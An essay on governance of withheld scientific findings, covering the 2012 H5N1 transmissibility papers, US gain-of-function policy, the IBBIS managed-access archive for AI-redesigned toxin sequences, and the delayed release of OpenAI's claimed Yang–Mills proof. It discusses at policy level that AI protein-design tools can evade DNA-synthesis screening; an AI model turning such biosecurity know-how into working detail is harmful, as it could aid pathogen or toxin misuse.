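An American advisory board recommended removing parts of a paper on bird flu by virologists in Rotterdam. An international meeting then favoured publishing it in full, and the board changed its mind. In 2012 the Dutch government used export law to decide whether the paper could be published. Each of these bodies had expertise or legal power, but none had clear authority over a finding that could affect people everywhere.

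By 2011, the H5N1 influenza virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Almost all of them had caught it from birds, because it did not spread easily between people. That year two groups reported that they had made forms of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research. The results suggested that the virus could one day start a pandemic, but the papers also described changes that someone might try to copy.

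### An American board that could only advise

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse. According to the 2024 charter in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from virology to law enforcement. Officials from at least eight departments and offices attend without a vote. The NIH provides the staff, and one of its employees calls the meetings and approves the agendas. The NIH also ran the board in 2012, so it organised the review of the H5N1 experiments it had paid for.

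The board read both manuscripts in the autumn of 2011. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members valued the warning about a pandemic but feared that the details would let others make such a virus. In December they recommended that the journals publish the papers without those details.

The government passed this advice to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) points out that American law did not stop the authors from posting the papers online. The editors of *Science* replied that their decision would depend heavily on a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them, but no such plan existed.

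### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the papers on 16 and 17 February 2012. It invited people who were directly involved in the studies or knew about them, according to the notice in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2012). Just over twenty people came, most of them influenza scientists or public health officials. Fouchier, Kawaoka, journal editors and funders attended.

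The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that participants agreed research on how H5N1 spreads should continue. But they extended a pause on such experiments that influenza researchers had begun in January, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that two Americans did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute.

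Influenza specialists were well placed to judge how much the results would help laboratories that track the virus. But many of them did similar research, so stricter publication rules would have affected their own work. WHO had called the meeting to clarify technical questions, and nobody had given the participants a mandate to weigh the risk of bioterrorism on everyone else's behalf. Seton Hall University's *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* predicted that the next stages would be far more political, because they would raise questions about who takes part and how they decide.

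Indonesia, where H5N1 was circulating, stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratory network in the winter of 2006–07, arguing that foreign companies used them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's member states adopted a framework under which countries share viruses and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. That December WHO warned that the new H5N1 research could undermine this agreement (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Appendix B*, 2013).

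Fouchier's group had worked with viruses from patients in Indonesia, and Kawaoka's with viruses partly from patients in Vietnam. These countries had supplied the viruses, but under the American recommendation an American board would have decided which details of the research they could see. They had representatives in Geneva but no vote on the board, although their people were among the most likely to die in an outbreak and to benefit from better surveillance. In Buchanan and Keohane's terms, they had not consented to the board's authority, even indirectly. By March most of the board shared part of their concern, fearing that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect public health and would cooperate less as a result.

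### The board changes its mind

The US health department called the board back for a closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on H5N1 in nature and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

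The board's stated test favours publication unless misuse could pose "a significant and near-term risk", or the danger is so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought the revised papers passed because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters disagreed about what Fouchier's paper showed. They thought his viruses appeared to have both properties, and that the paper would enable misuse in the near term.

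They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the results to improve surveillance and help officials choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority doubted that the virus would evolve in nature as it had in the laboratory, and warned that watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones.

In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributed the reversal to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, gave a less flattering explanation in a letter to the NIH that leaked in April. He complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication, and that some of the experts who addressed the board did the same kind of research. The NIH defended the meeting. (Osterholm directs CIDRAP,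 the University of Minnesota centre whose news service covered the dispute closely.)

Outsiders cannot settle this argument because the session was closed and some of the evidence was classified. New evidence can change minds honestly, and six members resisted whatever pressure there was. But the NIH controlled the agenda, so it could have influenced the result, and its interest in the research gave critics reason to suspect that it had. The board did at least publish its vote and the reasons on both sides, whereas Breit's subcommittee, which screened fission papers in 1940, offered authors nothing comparable.

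The NSABB (2012) explained in a press statement that its recommendations would go to the NIH director and the health secretary, whose department would then decide whether to accept them. The secretary agreed with the board on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the details that the board had wanted to cut in December were public within about six months.

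### Why nobody built the need-to-know scheme

The board's first recommendation had assumed that people with a legitimate need, such as vaccine researchers and health officials, could still obtain the details. In March all 18 voting members agreed that a way to give these people access was critically needed, and the board urged the government to create one quickly. The board mentioned "complex questions", many of them legal, but did not explain them.

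The participants in Geneva had already concluded that nobody could set up such a scheme soon enough for these papers. They could not settle who would hold the details, who could see them, or on what conditions. A short list of recipients would probably have left out laboratories in countries where H5N1 was spreading. A list long enough to include them would have covered hundreds of people under many governments, and a single leak would have ended the secrecy.

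American law made sharing even harder. If the authors had agreed to leave details out permanently, those details would probably have lost the fundamental research exclusion from export controls, and sending them from Wisconsin to a laboratory in Hanoi might have required a licence. Classifying them would have excluded most of the foreign scientists the scheme was meant to serve. Fouchier's data were in Rotterdam, where the American government could do little beyond attaching conditions to his funding.

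After the March vote, the scheme also lost its first use, because once both papers were in print there was nothing left to distribute. Neither the journals nor the authors had a reason to keep pressing for it. Researchers have since built a managed-access scheme for data on AI-designed toxins. The board had no such scheme in 2012, so it had to choose between sharing the details with everyone and sharing them with almost no one. Some members may have voted for publication more because of that limited choice than because they were confident the paper was safe.

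### The Dutch licence

According to Arms Control Law, many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper, but export control was their only legal tool. European Union rules restrict exports of dangerous influenza viruses and related technical data, but exempt basic scientific research. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, discussed the case on 8 March with the ministers of health and justice and with Henk Bleker, a junior minister for economic affairs and agriculture. Unlike the body in Geneva, this process gave the Dutch public elected representatives who could question the government's position.

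The government maintained that the exemption did not apply. Fouchier said he would never request an export permit for a manuscript because that would set a precedent for censorship, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. But he faced up to six years in prison if he published without one. He applied under protest on 24 April, the date given in GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). Bleker granted the licence three days later, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

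The licence came a week after the American health secretary had accepted the board's advice, and it let the paper go ahead. It was important because the Dutch government had claimed the power to keep the paper from readers in every country by refusing a licence. *Science* is an American journal, so the government treated sending it the manuscript as an export. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, told Arms Control Law that a paper in a Dutch-owned journal published in the Netherlands might formally need no licence, even though it would spread worldwide online. The legal risk to an author therefore depended partly on where the journal was, which has little to do with how dangerous the paper is.

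Erasmus Medical Center sued to overturn the licence requirement, arguing that Fouchier's study was basic research and that his methods were already well known. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. The American exclusion depends on whether researchers plan to publish and are free to do so, while the Dutch court's test depends on the experiment's purpose. On that reading, research loses the exemption if it has a practical aim, as most medical research does.

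On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment on procedural grounds. Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it, the court reasoned, so the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeal court did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence. In August the Dutch government nevertheless told other countries that the proceedings had vindicated its approach. The annulment does not support that claim, because it removed the only ruling in the government's favour.

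In Van der Bruggen's reading, scientists would still have to ask for a licence, and anyone who objected should go to court before applying. A researcher who applies and gets the licence loses the chance to contest the requirement, while one who publishes without applying risks prosecution. Suing first could take years. The Erasmus case ended more than three years after Fouchier received his licence, long after his paper was published.

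The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had recommended a standing commission that scientists could consult during a project, before any dispute over its findings, particularly on political and security questions outside their expertise. The government rejected this in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices already had the necessary experience. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices are part of the government and so not independent. Under the existing arrangement, scientists get advice from the same government that can refuse them an export licence.

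### The board after the 2025 executive order

The NSABB still formally exists, but in September 2026 the NIH's page for the board showed no sign of recent public work. The page listed five voting members, so three would make a quorum. The most recent meeting listed was in November 2024, although the list is incomplete and omits the closed session of March 2012. The charter on the page dates from April 2024 and expires after two years unless the government renews it. Federal law requires the board, so an expired charter would not abolish it, but the board could do little without one.

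In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding, until a new policy was in place, for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and does not mention the NSABB. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes making a pathogen more transmissible when this could have serious consequences for society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) concludes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such work, but the definition supports his reading.

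Proposals that might meet the definition go to a new review body, which agencies must establish by 18 October 2026. It will advise the agency considering the grant, usually within 90 days, and publish its members' names and an annual report. The policy calls this body independent, although its members will include government officials, and intelligence agencies may contribute to its assessments. The policy gives applicants no right of appeal, though agencies could add one in their own guidance. A Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would instead create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by statute.

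The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are broad enough to impede work on infectious disease, CIDRAP reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The main change in who may withhold a finding is that the government now makes its decision before the experiment. Like the restraint agreed at Asilomar, this has the advantage of leaving no result to withhold.

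Researchers will still get dangerous results they did not expect. The policy requires them to stop work and notify the funding agency within 24 hours, but it does not name anyone to decide whether they may publish what they have already found. It suggests that journals consider stricter review, and it tells universities to "avoid public release of information compromising national security". A university that breaks the policy could lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years, but the policy has no penalty for keeping a useful result secret, so a cautious university will tend to withhold results.

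Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. An AI system could therefore predict which mutations would make a virus spread faster, and the policy would apply only when someone proposed to make the virus. The NSABB's latest assignment was to advise on this kind of work, including when developers should release biological AI models and data. But the assignment was tied to the 2024 research policy that the new one replaced, and the White House has assigned a group of government agencies to monitor AI in biology.

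## A managed archive for data on AI-designed toxins

In October 2025 a group led by Microsoft researchers published a paper in *Science* without some of its data and code, and let qualified researchers apply for the rest. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI can redesign dangerous proteins so that the software DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders may miss them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the withheld material and releases it to approved applicants. This kind of scheme is called managed access, and nobody was able to set one up for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

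The researchers helped to reduce the danger before they published. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and waited to publish until the companies had widely adopted improved screening. They took this approach from computer security, where researchers often keep a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it.

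The researchers also had to decide whom to tell in the meantime. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they were willing to include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Keeping the secret from such a person would have achieved little. But the rule favoured existing experts and gave no say to the public, who would suffer if someone misused the finding.

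### What the authors held back

The authors consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some advised full openness so that other researchers could check and extend the work, while others advised restraint. No agency took over the decision, so it stayed with the authors.

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint released in December 2024, left out much of what later appeared in *Science*. The journal's peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, said on Microsoft's research podcast that this request led to a "perpetual gatekeeping strategy", in which a committee would review requests for the material indefinitely. He took the idea to IBBIS, whose staff helped work out the terms, and *Science* accepted them.

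Tessa Alexanian, who works at IBBIS and is also an author of the paper, explained on the podcast how the group chose what to withhold. They asked what someone might do with each kind of data, and whether publishing it would add to the risk. This is the right comparison, because the design tools were open source and a capable person could have assembled a similar process without the authors' files. The archive therefore mainly denies an attacker a shortcut. The group sorted the material into three tiers, in order of how much they thought it might help an attacker:

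1. the redesigned protein sequences
2. the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged
3. the code for the whole process.

Microsoft's written account also counts low-risk summaries as a tier.

Deciding what to publish and how took much longer than the research. Bruce Wittmann, the paper's first author, recalled that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two and that the group wrote the paper within a month. The decision then took another year and a half to two years. He hopes other teams will be faster now that they have an example to follow.

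The approach worked partly because the authors could separate the warning from the most sensitive details. Readers can learn that screening has a weakness, and that companies have improved the screening, without seeing the redesigned sequences. In the physician's case, an archive could hold the list of mutations, but doctors without access would have to take part of the evidence for the treatment on trust.

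### Applying for access

A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and how she plans to use it. An expert biosecurity committee reviews the request. Alexanian said most people should be able to get access, and that the group had focused on what would disqualify an applicant. The group based the process on the checks DNA-synthesis companies already make on their customers. An applicant needs a reason for wanting the data and a connection to a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one.

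Approved users sign an agreement with IBBIS that sets out how they will use the material and forbids them to disclose it. The agreement is a contract, so it binds only the people who sign it. Someone who independently produces similar sequences can publish them unless a law forbids it. If the agreement limits what a university user in the United States can publish about her own results, those results might lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls.

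IBBIS gives a refused applicant a list of its reasons and invites her to reply if she thinks they are wrong. Her reply may lead IBBIS to reconsider, but neither Alexanian nor Microsoft mentions an appeal to anyone outside the organisation. She can still argue her case, because the dispute is mostly about her own credentials and plans. She would find it much harder to contest the tier itself, as would an outsider challenging Restricted Data.

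It is unclear how many people had applied by late 2026, or how many IBBIS had refused. The numbers matter because "recognisable" leaves room for judgement. Suppose a small company in Vietnam asks for the sequences to test screening software it wants to build. A committee that knows the large American and European laboratories might have more doubts about this company than about a similar one in Boston, even if no member meant to be unfair. If IBBIS turned away many such applicants, each would know about its own refusal, but outsiders could not see the pattern.

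Vivli, a nonprofit archive of clinical trial data, publishes a list of the requests that data owners have refused. *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* gives the owner, the title of the proposed research and the reason for each refusal. For example, Pfizer refused a request for data on Crohn's disease treatments because it fell outside the company's sharing policy. IBBIS has more reason to keep titles private, because the title of a biosecurity project could reveal what its author hopes to find. It could still publish a yearly count of refusals by tier, country and reason without revealing anything dangerous.

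### Money, closure and release

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and running the application process in perpetuity. The company modelled this on a long-term study of AI at Stanford, which has an endowment meant to last as long as the university. Microsoft did not disclose the amount in its announcement. An endowment gives the archive more independence than a yearly grant would, because Microsoft cannot threaten to stop the next payment if it dislikes a decision. It also means a lack of money is unlikely to force anyone to ask whether the archive is still useful.

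If IBBIS can no longer run the archive, trusted organisations are to take over. Microsoft does not name these organisations or say who would choose them. Planning for a handover is sensible because IBBIS is young. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, launched it as an independent organisation in February 2024.

The terms also allow IBBIS or its successor to release the material when the risk has subsided. Microsoft gives no date, no test for how low the risk must be and no procedure for outsiders to request release. It also doesn't mention moving material between tiers. Moving material to a looser tier would be easy enough, but moving it to a stricter one would not recall the copies that users already had.

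The case for secrecy will probably weaken fairly soon. James Diggans, an author who works at the synthesis company Twist Bioscience, said on the podcast that the AI tools in the study were already two years old when the paper appeared. He wanted someone to repeat the work every six months. As newer tools make such sequences easier to produce, the archive's files will save an attacker less effort. But the files could become more sensitive if someone found that current screening still missed a particular group of the sequences, so age alone would not justify releasing everything. A scheduled review could catch both changes. Under the published description, the data could stay restricted because nobody had a duty to look at them again.

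### Grading the data that train biological models

The IBBIS archive holds material from one paper. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would restrict much larger data collections, because developers could use the data to train AI models that help design dangerous pathogens.

In early 2026, a group of researchers proposed grading biological data by how much each type is likely to add to such abilities, with stricter access controls at each higher grade. The proposal concentrates on new data about viruses, especially data that link genetic changes to how well a virus spreads, how severe a disease it causes or how it escapes immunity. The researchers want controls in place before these data become generally available to AI developers, and they offer their grades as hypotheses for others to test.

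Grading whole types of data is harder than grading the particular files from the *Science* paper, because its authors knew roughly what an attacker could do without those files. Someone grading a type of data has to predict what a future model might learn from it in combination with the rest of its training data. Mistakes would also do more harm. If the paper's sequences are put in too strict a tier, a few researchers lose some time, but grading virus data too strictly could slow work on vaccines and treatments in many laboratories. The loss would be worst during an outbreak, when laboratories need to share this kind of data quickly.

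Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, supports tiered access to the very large datasets that researchers will produce in the coming years. She acknowledges that nobody has settled how broad the controls must be. They might cover only data on human pathogens, or they might have to extend to other biological data, which would restrict many people whose work has no obvious connection to weapons.

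NTI has also proposed tiers for AI tools themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which covers how to judge a tool's risk, which users count as legitimate and how to verify them. NTI argues that managed access also allows oversight of how people use a tool. A data archive allows less oversight, because its operators cannot monitor what users do with a file after downloading it.

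These proposals differ from the IBBIS scheme most clearly in who would have authority. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University suggested that Congress establish a process to decide whether particularly sensitive American datasets should be available only through managed access. It expected the Commerce Department and research funding agencies to play key roles. A process established by Congress would have a public mandate, but a researcher who was refused access might not get a fair hearing if Congress shielded these decisions from the courts, as it has done with export decisions.

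### Expert consent without a public mandate

The authors chose IBBIS to guard their data, and *Science* agreed. Microsoft says that, to its knowledge, no leading journal had ever before formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard. Everyone involved knew the subject well, and the peer reviewers could press for more disclosure because the authors wanted to publish. But no public body gave IBBIS the task, and the reviewers had no more influence once the paper was published.

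The people involved also had overlapping roles. Alexanian helped write the paper, sort its data into tiers and design the access rules, and she works for the organisation that applies those rules. Other authors came from Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which sell synthetic DNA, and from RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. These companies learned of the weakness early, while a new competitor has to apply to see the data. Nothing suggests that any of them has exploited this, but the arrangement leaves a rejected competitor with no clearly independent person to ask for a second opinion.

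The same small group is active elsewhere in the field. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Jacob Beal of RTX BBN and Lababidi, describes a consortium that coordinates the response when someone finds a weakness in screening software. Coordination makes sense because, as they explain, such weaknesses tend to affect several tools at once, and a careless announcement about one company's software could expose its competitors too. But Alexanian and Beal also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Few people have the necessary expertise, so some overlap is hard to avoid. An outside member with no stake in screening could still check how the others use their expertise.

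Defenders of the scheme can reply that the realistic alternative was worse. No public body was ready to take the data, so the authors would probably have kept the files and answered requests as they pleased. They might have refused researchers without giving reasons, or not replied at all. Under the IBBIS scheme, researchers know where to apply and what might disqualify them, and they can dispute the reasons they are given. Because the terms are public, critics can also identify gaps, such as the missing release date, and ask IBBIS to fill them.

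This reply is persuasive for the archive as it stands. The archive needs much less authority than a secrecy order, because it does not stop anyone else from doing the same research and publishing it. It also meets Buchanan and Keohane's condition of comparative benefit fairly well, since approved researchers get data they might otherwise never have seen. The body that runs it lacks a public mandate, but this is a modest fault because it looks after one group's files with that group's consent.

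IBBIS would need a public mandate and an independent appeals process if authors no longer had a choice about using its archive, because its authority would no longer come from the scientists whose work it restricts. If leading journals began to require authors to deposit such data with IBBIS before publication, for example, a scientist who thought her results were safe to publish in full would have to accept the judgement of a private committee. Microsoft hopes the scheme will become a template for sensitive research in other fields, and Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already discussing a similar process with others who hold risky data.

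## OpenAI's physics proof and the committee that kept it back

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved an important result in mathematical physics, but it did not publish the proof. Five physicists had the 1,147-page manuscript and kept it back for about a month. The only reason given was that they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct, and nobody claimed that it was dangerous.

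### What OpenAI said it had proved

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians had never proved that the equations define a consistent theory. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution. A solution must prove that the theory is mathematically well defined (existence) and that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero (the mass gap).

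OpenAI claimed to have proved existence but not the mass gap. It also claimed existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and for "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and all forces except gravity.

According to OpenAI's announcement, its models wrote the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and the proof for quantum chromodynamics on 18 September. The company then waited until 16 October, when it finished translating the Yang–Mills proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

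A successful Lean check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, but someone still has to confirm that those definitions describe Yang–Mills theory and that the conclusion is the one the company announced. Mathematicians had a recent reason to worry about this. On 8 September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about fluid flow, with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

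### The committee and the manuscript

OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form and lead a group that would examine the physics results. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука reports in *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) that Gross recruited the other four members: Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton, and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. OpenAI called the outside experts "shepherds". Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company let Gross's group decide when to release the material. The physicists therefore decided to withhold it, but they had that power only because OpenAI gave it to them.

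According to Hindustan Times, the committee said that before releasing the proof it "would like to be convinced that it is correct". This was reasonable, but outsiders had no release date to expect, since only the committee could say when it was convinced.

On 10 November the committee's members said they were satisfied with the Yang–Mills proof. They published about a million lines of Lean code with an assessment. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked whether the code matched the prize problem. They still held back the manuscript, writing that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

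Once the committee had accepted the code, doubt about correctness was no longer a good reason to withhold the Yang–Mills part of the manuscript. That part was now mainly useful as an explanation. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and the committee's most persistent critic, understood that the members planned to work through the manuscript and explain it themselves. The manuscript also covered the other two theories, which the committee had not yet assessed, so the committee might have had grounds to withhold those parts for longer.

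Woit reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups began using AI agents to reconstruct the explanation from it and publish the results. If he is right, keeping the Yang–Mills part secret achieved very little after 10 November, because the complete argument was already public in machine-readable form.

The committee released the manuscript in late November, acknowledging "a good deal of controversy about this decision". It defended the delay by explaining that OpenAI had brought the members an important claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and "we thought it our responsibility to check it carefully before distributing it". But according to Woit, their assessments of the other two theories were still highly incomplete when they released everything. The protest seems to have led them to release it before they had finished checking.

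### Results that OpenAI published at once

OpenAI handled a computer science result very differently on the same day. The result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve up to three variables. According to the exponential time hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as $2^{\delta n}$, where $n$ is the number of variables and $\delta$ is a positive constant. Hundreds of papers rely on this hypothesis. OpenAI said its model had found a faster method, which would disprove the hypothesis.

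Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. Three computer scientists agreed to organise an independent review: Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped to propose the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that the group recommended releasing the model's raw output for other researchers to examine, and OpenAI published it with the announcement. The three also warned readers not to treat their participation as certification. They asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI agreed to publish it and to fund a conference on the result.

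The paper and the code were public, so anyone could compare them. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the code proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but still one strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Keeping the proof secret would also have achieved little, because Anthropic announced the same day that its own model had disproved the hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports.

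Three weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called this a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. It complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (Indian Express, *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*). The association would probably have objected to any method of release, but others shared some of its concern. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London in late October complained that the AI companies had flooded the field with nearly unreadable papers and were keeping details secret.

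| Result | What the public received with the announcement | Role of outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| 722 mathematical manuscripts, 6 October | The manuscripts | No reviewers chosen in advance |
| Kakeya conjecture and related problems, 26 October | The model's output | Anyone could examine and explain it |
| Exponential time hypothesis, 26 October | The paper and Lean code | Three experts organised a review |
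| Yang–Mills and related theories, 26 October | A description of the claims | Five physicists examined the material and controlled its release |

### The mathematicians' advisory group

OpenAI already had advice on how to release such results. On 21 September it had announced an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. In the announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company said that a model it had started training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that the pace had surprised its mathematicians.

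Reports differ on who formed the group. The headline of WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) credits the company, and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* also describes the panel as OpenAI's creation. AGMAI says on its website that OpenAI approached some of the members about an external advisory board. Those members decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to create an independent group instead, and invited the others. OpenAI therefore prompted the group's formation but did not choose all its members.

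The nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They accept no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nobody else takes part in their conversations and that, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. The institute provides technical and legal support. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that the group may offer advice OpenAI has not requested but will not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress.

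AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) and says that a clear plurality of respondents supported them. This support gives the group some claim to speak for mathematicians, although the respondents were self-selected and nobody elected the group's members.

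The document opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If companies do it anyway, AGMAI wants them to release significant results as soon as possible. When a mathematician understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, the usual route of preprint, peer review and talks is enough. When nobody understands the proof yet, AGMAI recommends that the company:

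- search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, credit them, and rewrite the proof as a readable paper
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls
- disclose the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- translate the proof into a form a computer can check, unless this would cause an unacceptable delay
- explain how it chose the problems and, when it releases many results together, how many comparable problems its models failed to solve.

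The last recommendation matters because a company that publishes only its successes makes its models look more reliable than they are. AGMAI also asks companies to pay for the work of understanding the results, and to let existing nonprofit institutions decide who receives the money.

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published most of its results promptly, used Lean for major proofs and offered to fund the computer science conference. But it continued to test advanced problems on unreleased models, and it put the October manuscripts in its own GitHub repository. Engadget reports that it also made the outside groups responsible for ensuring that the results credited earlier researchers, whereas AGMAI had asked companies to do as much of this as they could themselves. OpenAI held back the Yang–Mills manuscript for more than five weeks while it finished the Lean code. Under AGMAI's advice,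 it could have released the manuscript earlier and stated that the code was incomplete.

The sharpest disagreement was over giving chosen experts access before everyone else. AGMAI advised companies against this the day before OpenAI announced its shepherds, according to Enter.co. UA.News lists unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection among the group's objections.

The physics committee is a good example of unequal access. OpenAI said it would claim no academic credit, and that members of each group would receive credit for the explanations they wrote. The five physicists could therefore start on the first explanation of a major result while other specialists had nothing to read. The computer scientists may also have seen their result early, but they had no such advantage over other readers after 26 October.

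A company benefits from an expert's reputation when readers trust its claim because a famous scientist is examining it. The computer scientists' warning about certification was a sensible precaution against this. The physicists gave no such warning once they had said they were satisfied. Mint ran a headline stating that AI had proved the theory trustworthy, but in the article below it the same physicists said they did not fully understand the manuscript.

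The selection of committee members can be biased even when everyone is honest, because a company is likely to approach people it expects to be interested and cooperative. Woit thought Jaffe was the only member with expertise in constructing such theories rigorously. AGMAI would have avoided the problem by publishing the material for everyone. After the announcement, AGMAI called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details, but the committee withheld the manuscript for about another month.

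### Checking a claim that is already public

The committee had good reasons to be careful. A mistake in a 1,147-page manuscript could waste months of other specialists' work, and people tend to assume that well-known physicists believe what they distribute. In September, leading mathematicians had also criticized AI companies in an open letter for solutions that often arrive "in a rush", without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work, as Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had just accused OpenAI of building on his Navier–Stokes work without credit, which the company denied.

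The committee compared its role to that of the moderators who check that papers are appropriate before they appear on arXiv, a website where physicists post papers before peer review. One critic replied that a fair comparison would be moderators who posted the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers but withheld the papers themselves. This reply is strong because readers see neither the claim nor the evidence when a moderator delays a paper, whereas OpenAI had already publicised its claim and the committee's delay kept back only the evidence.

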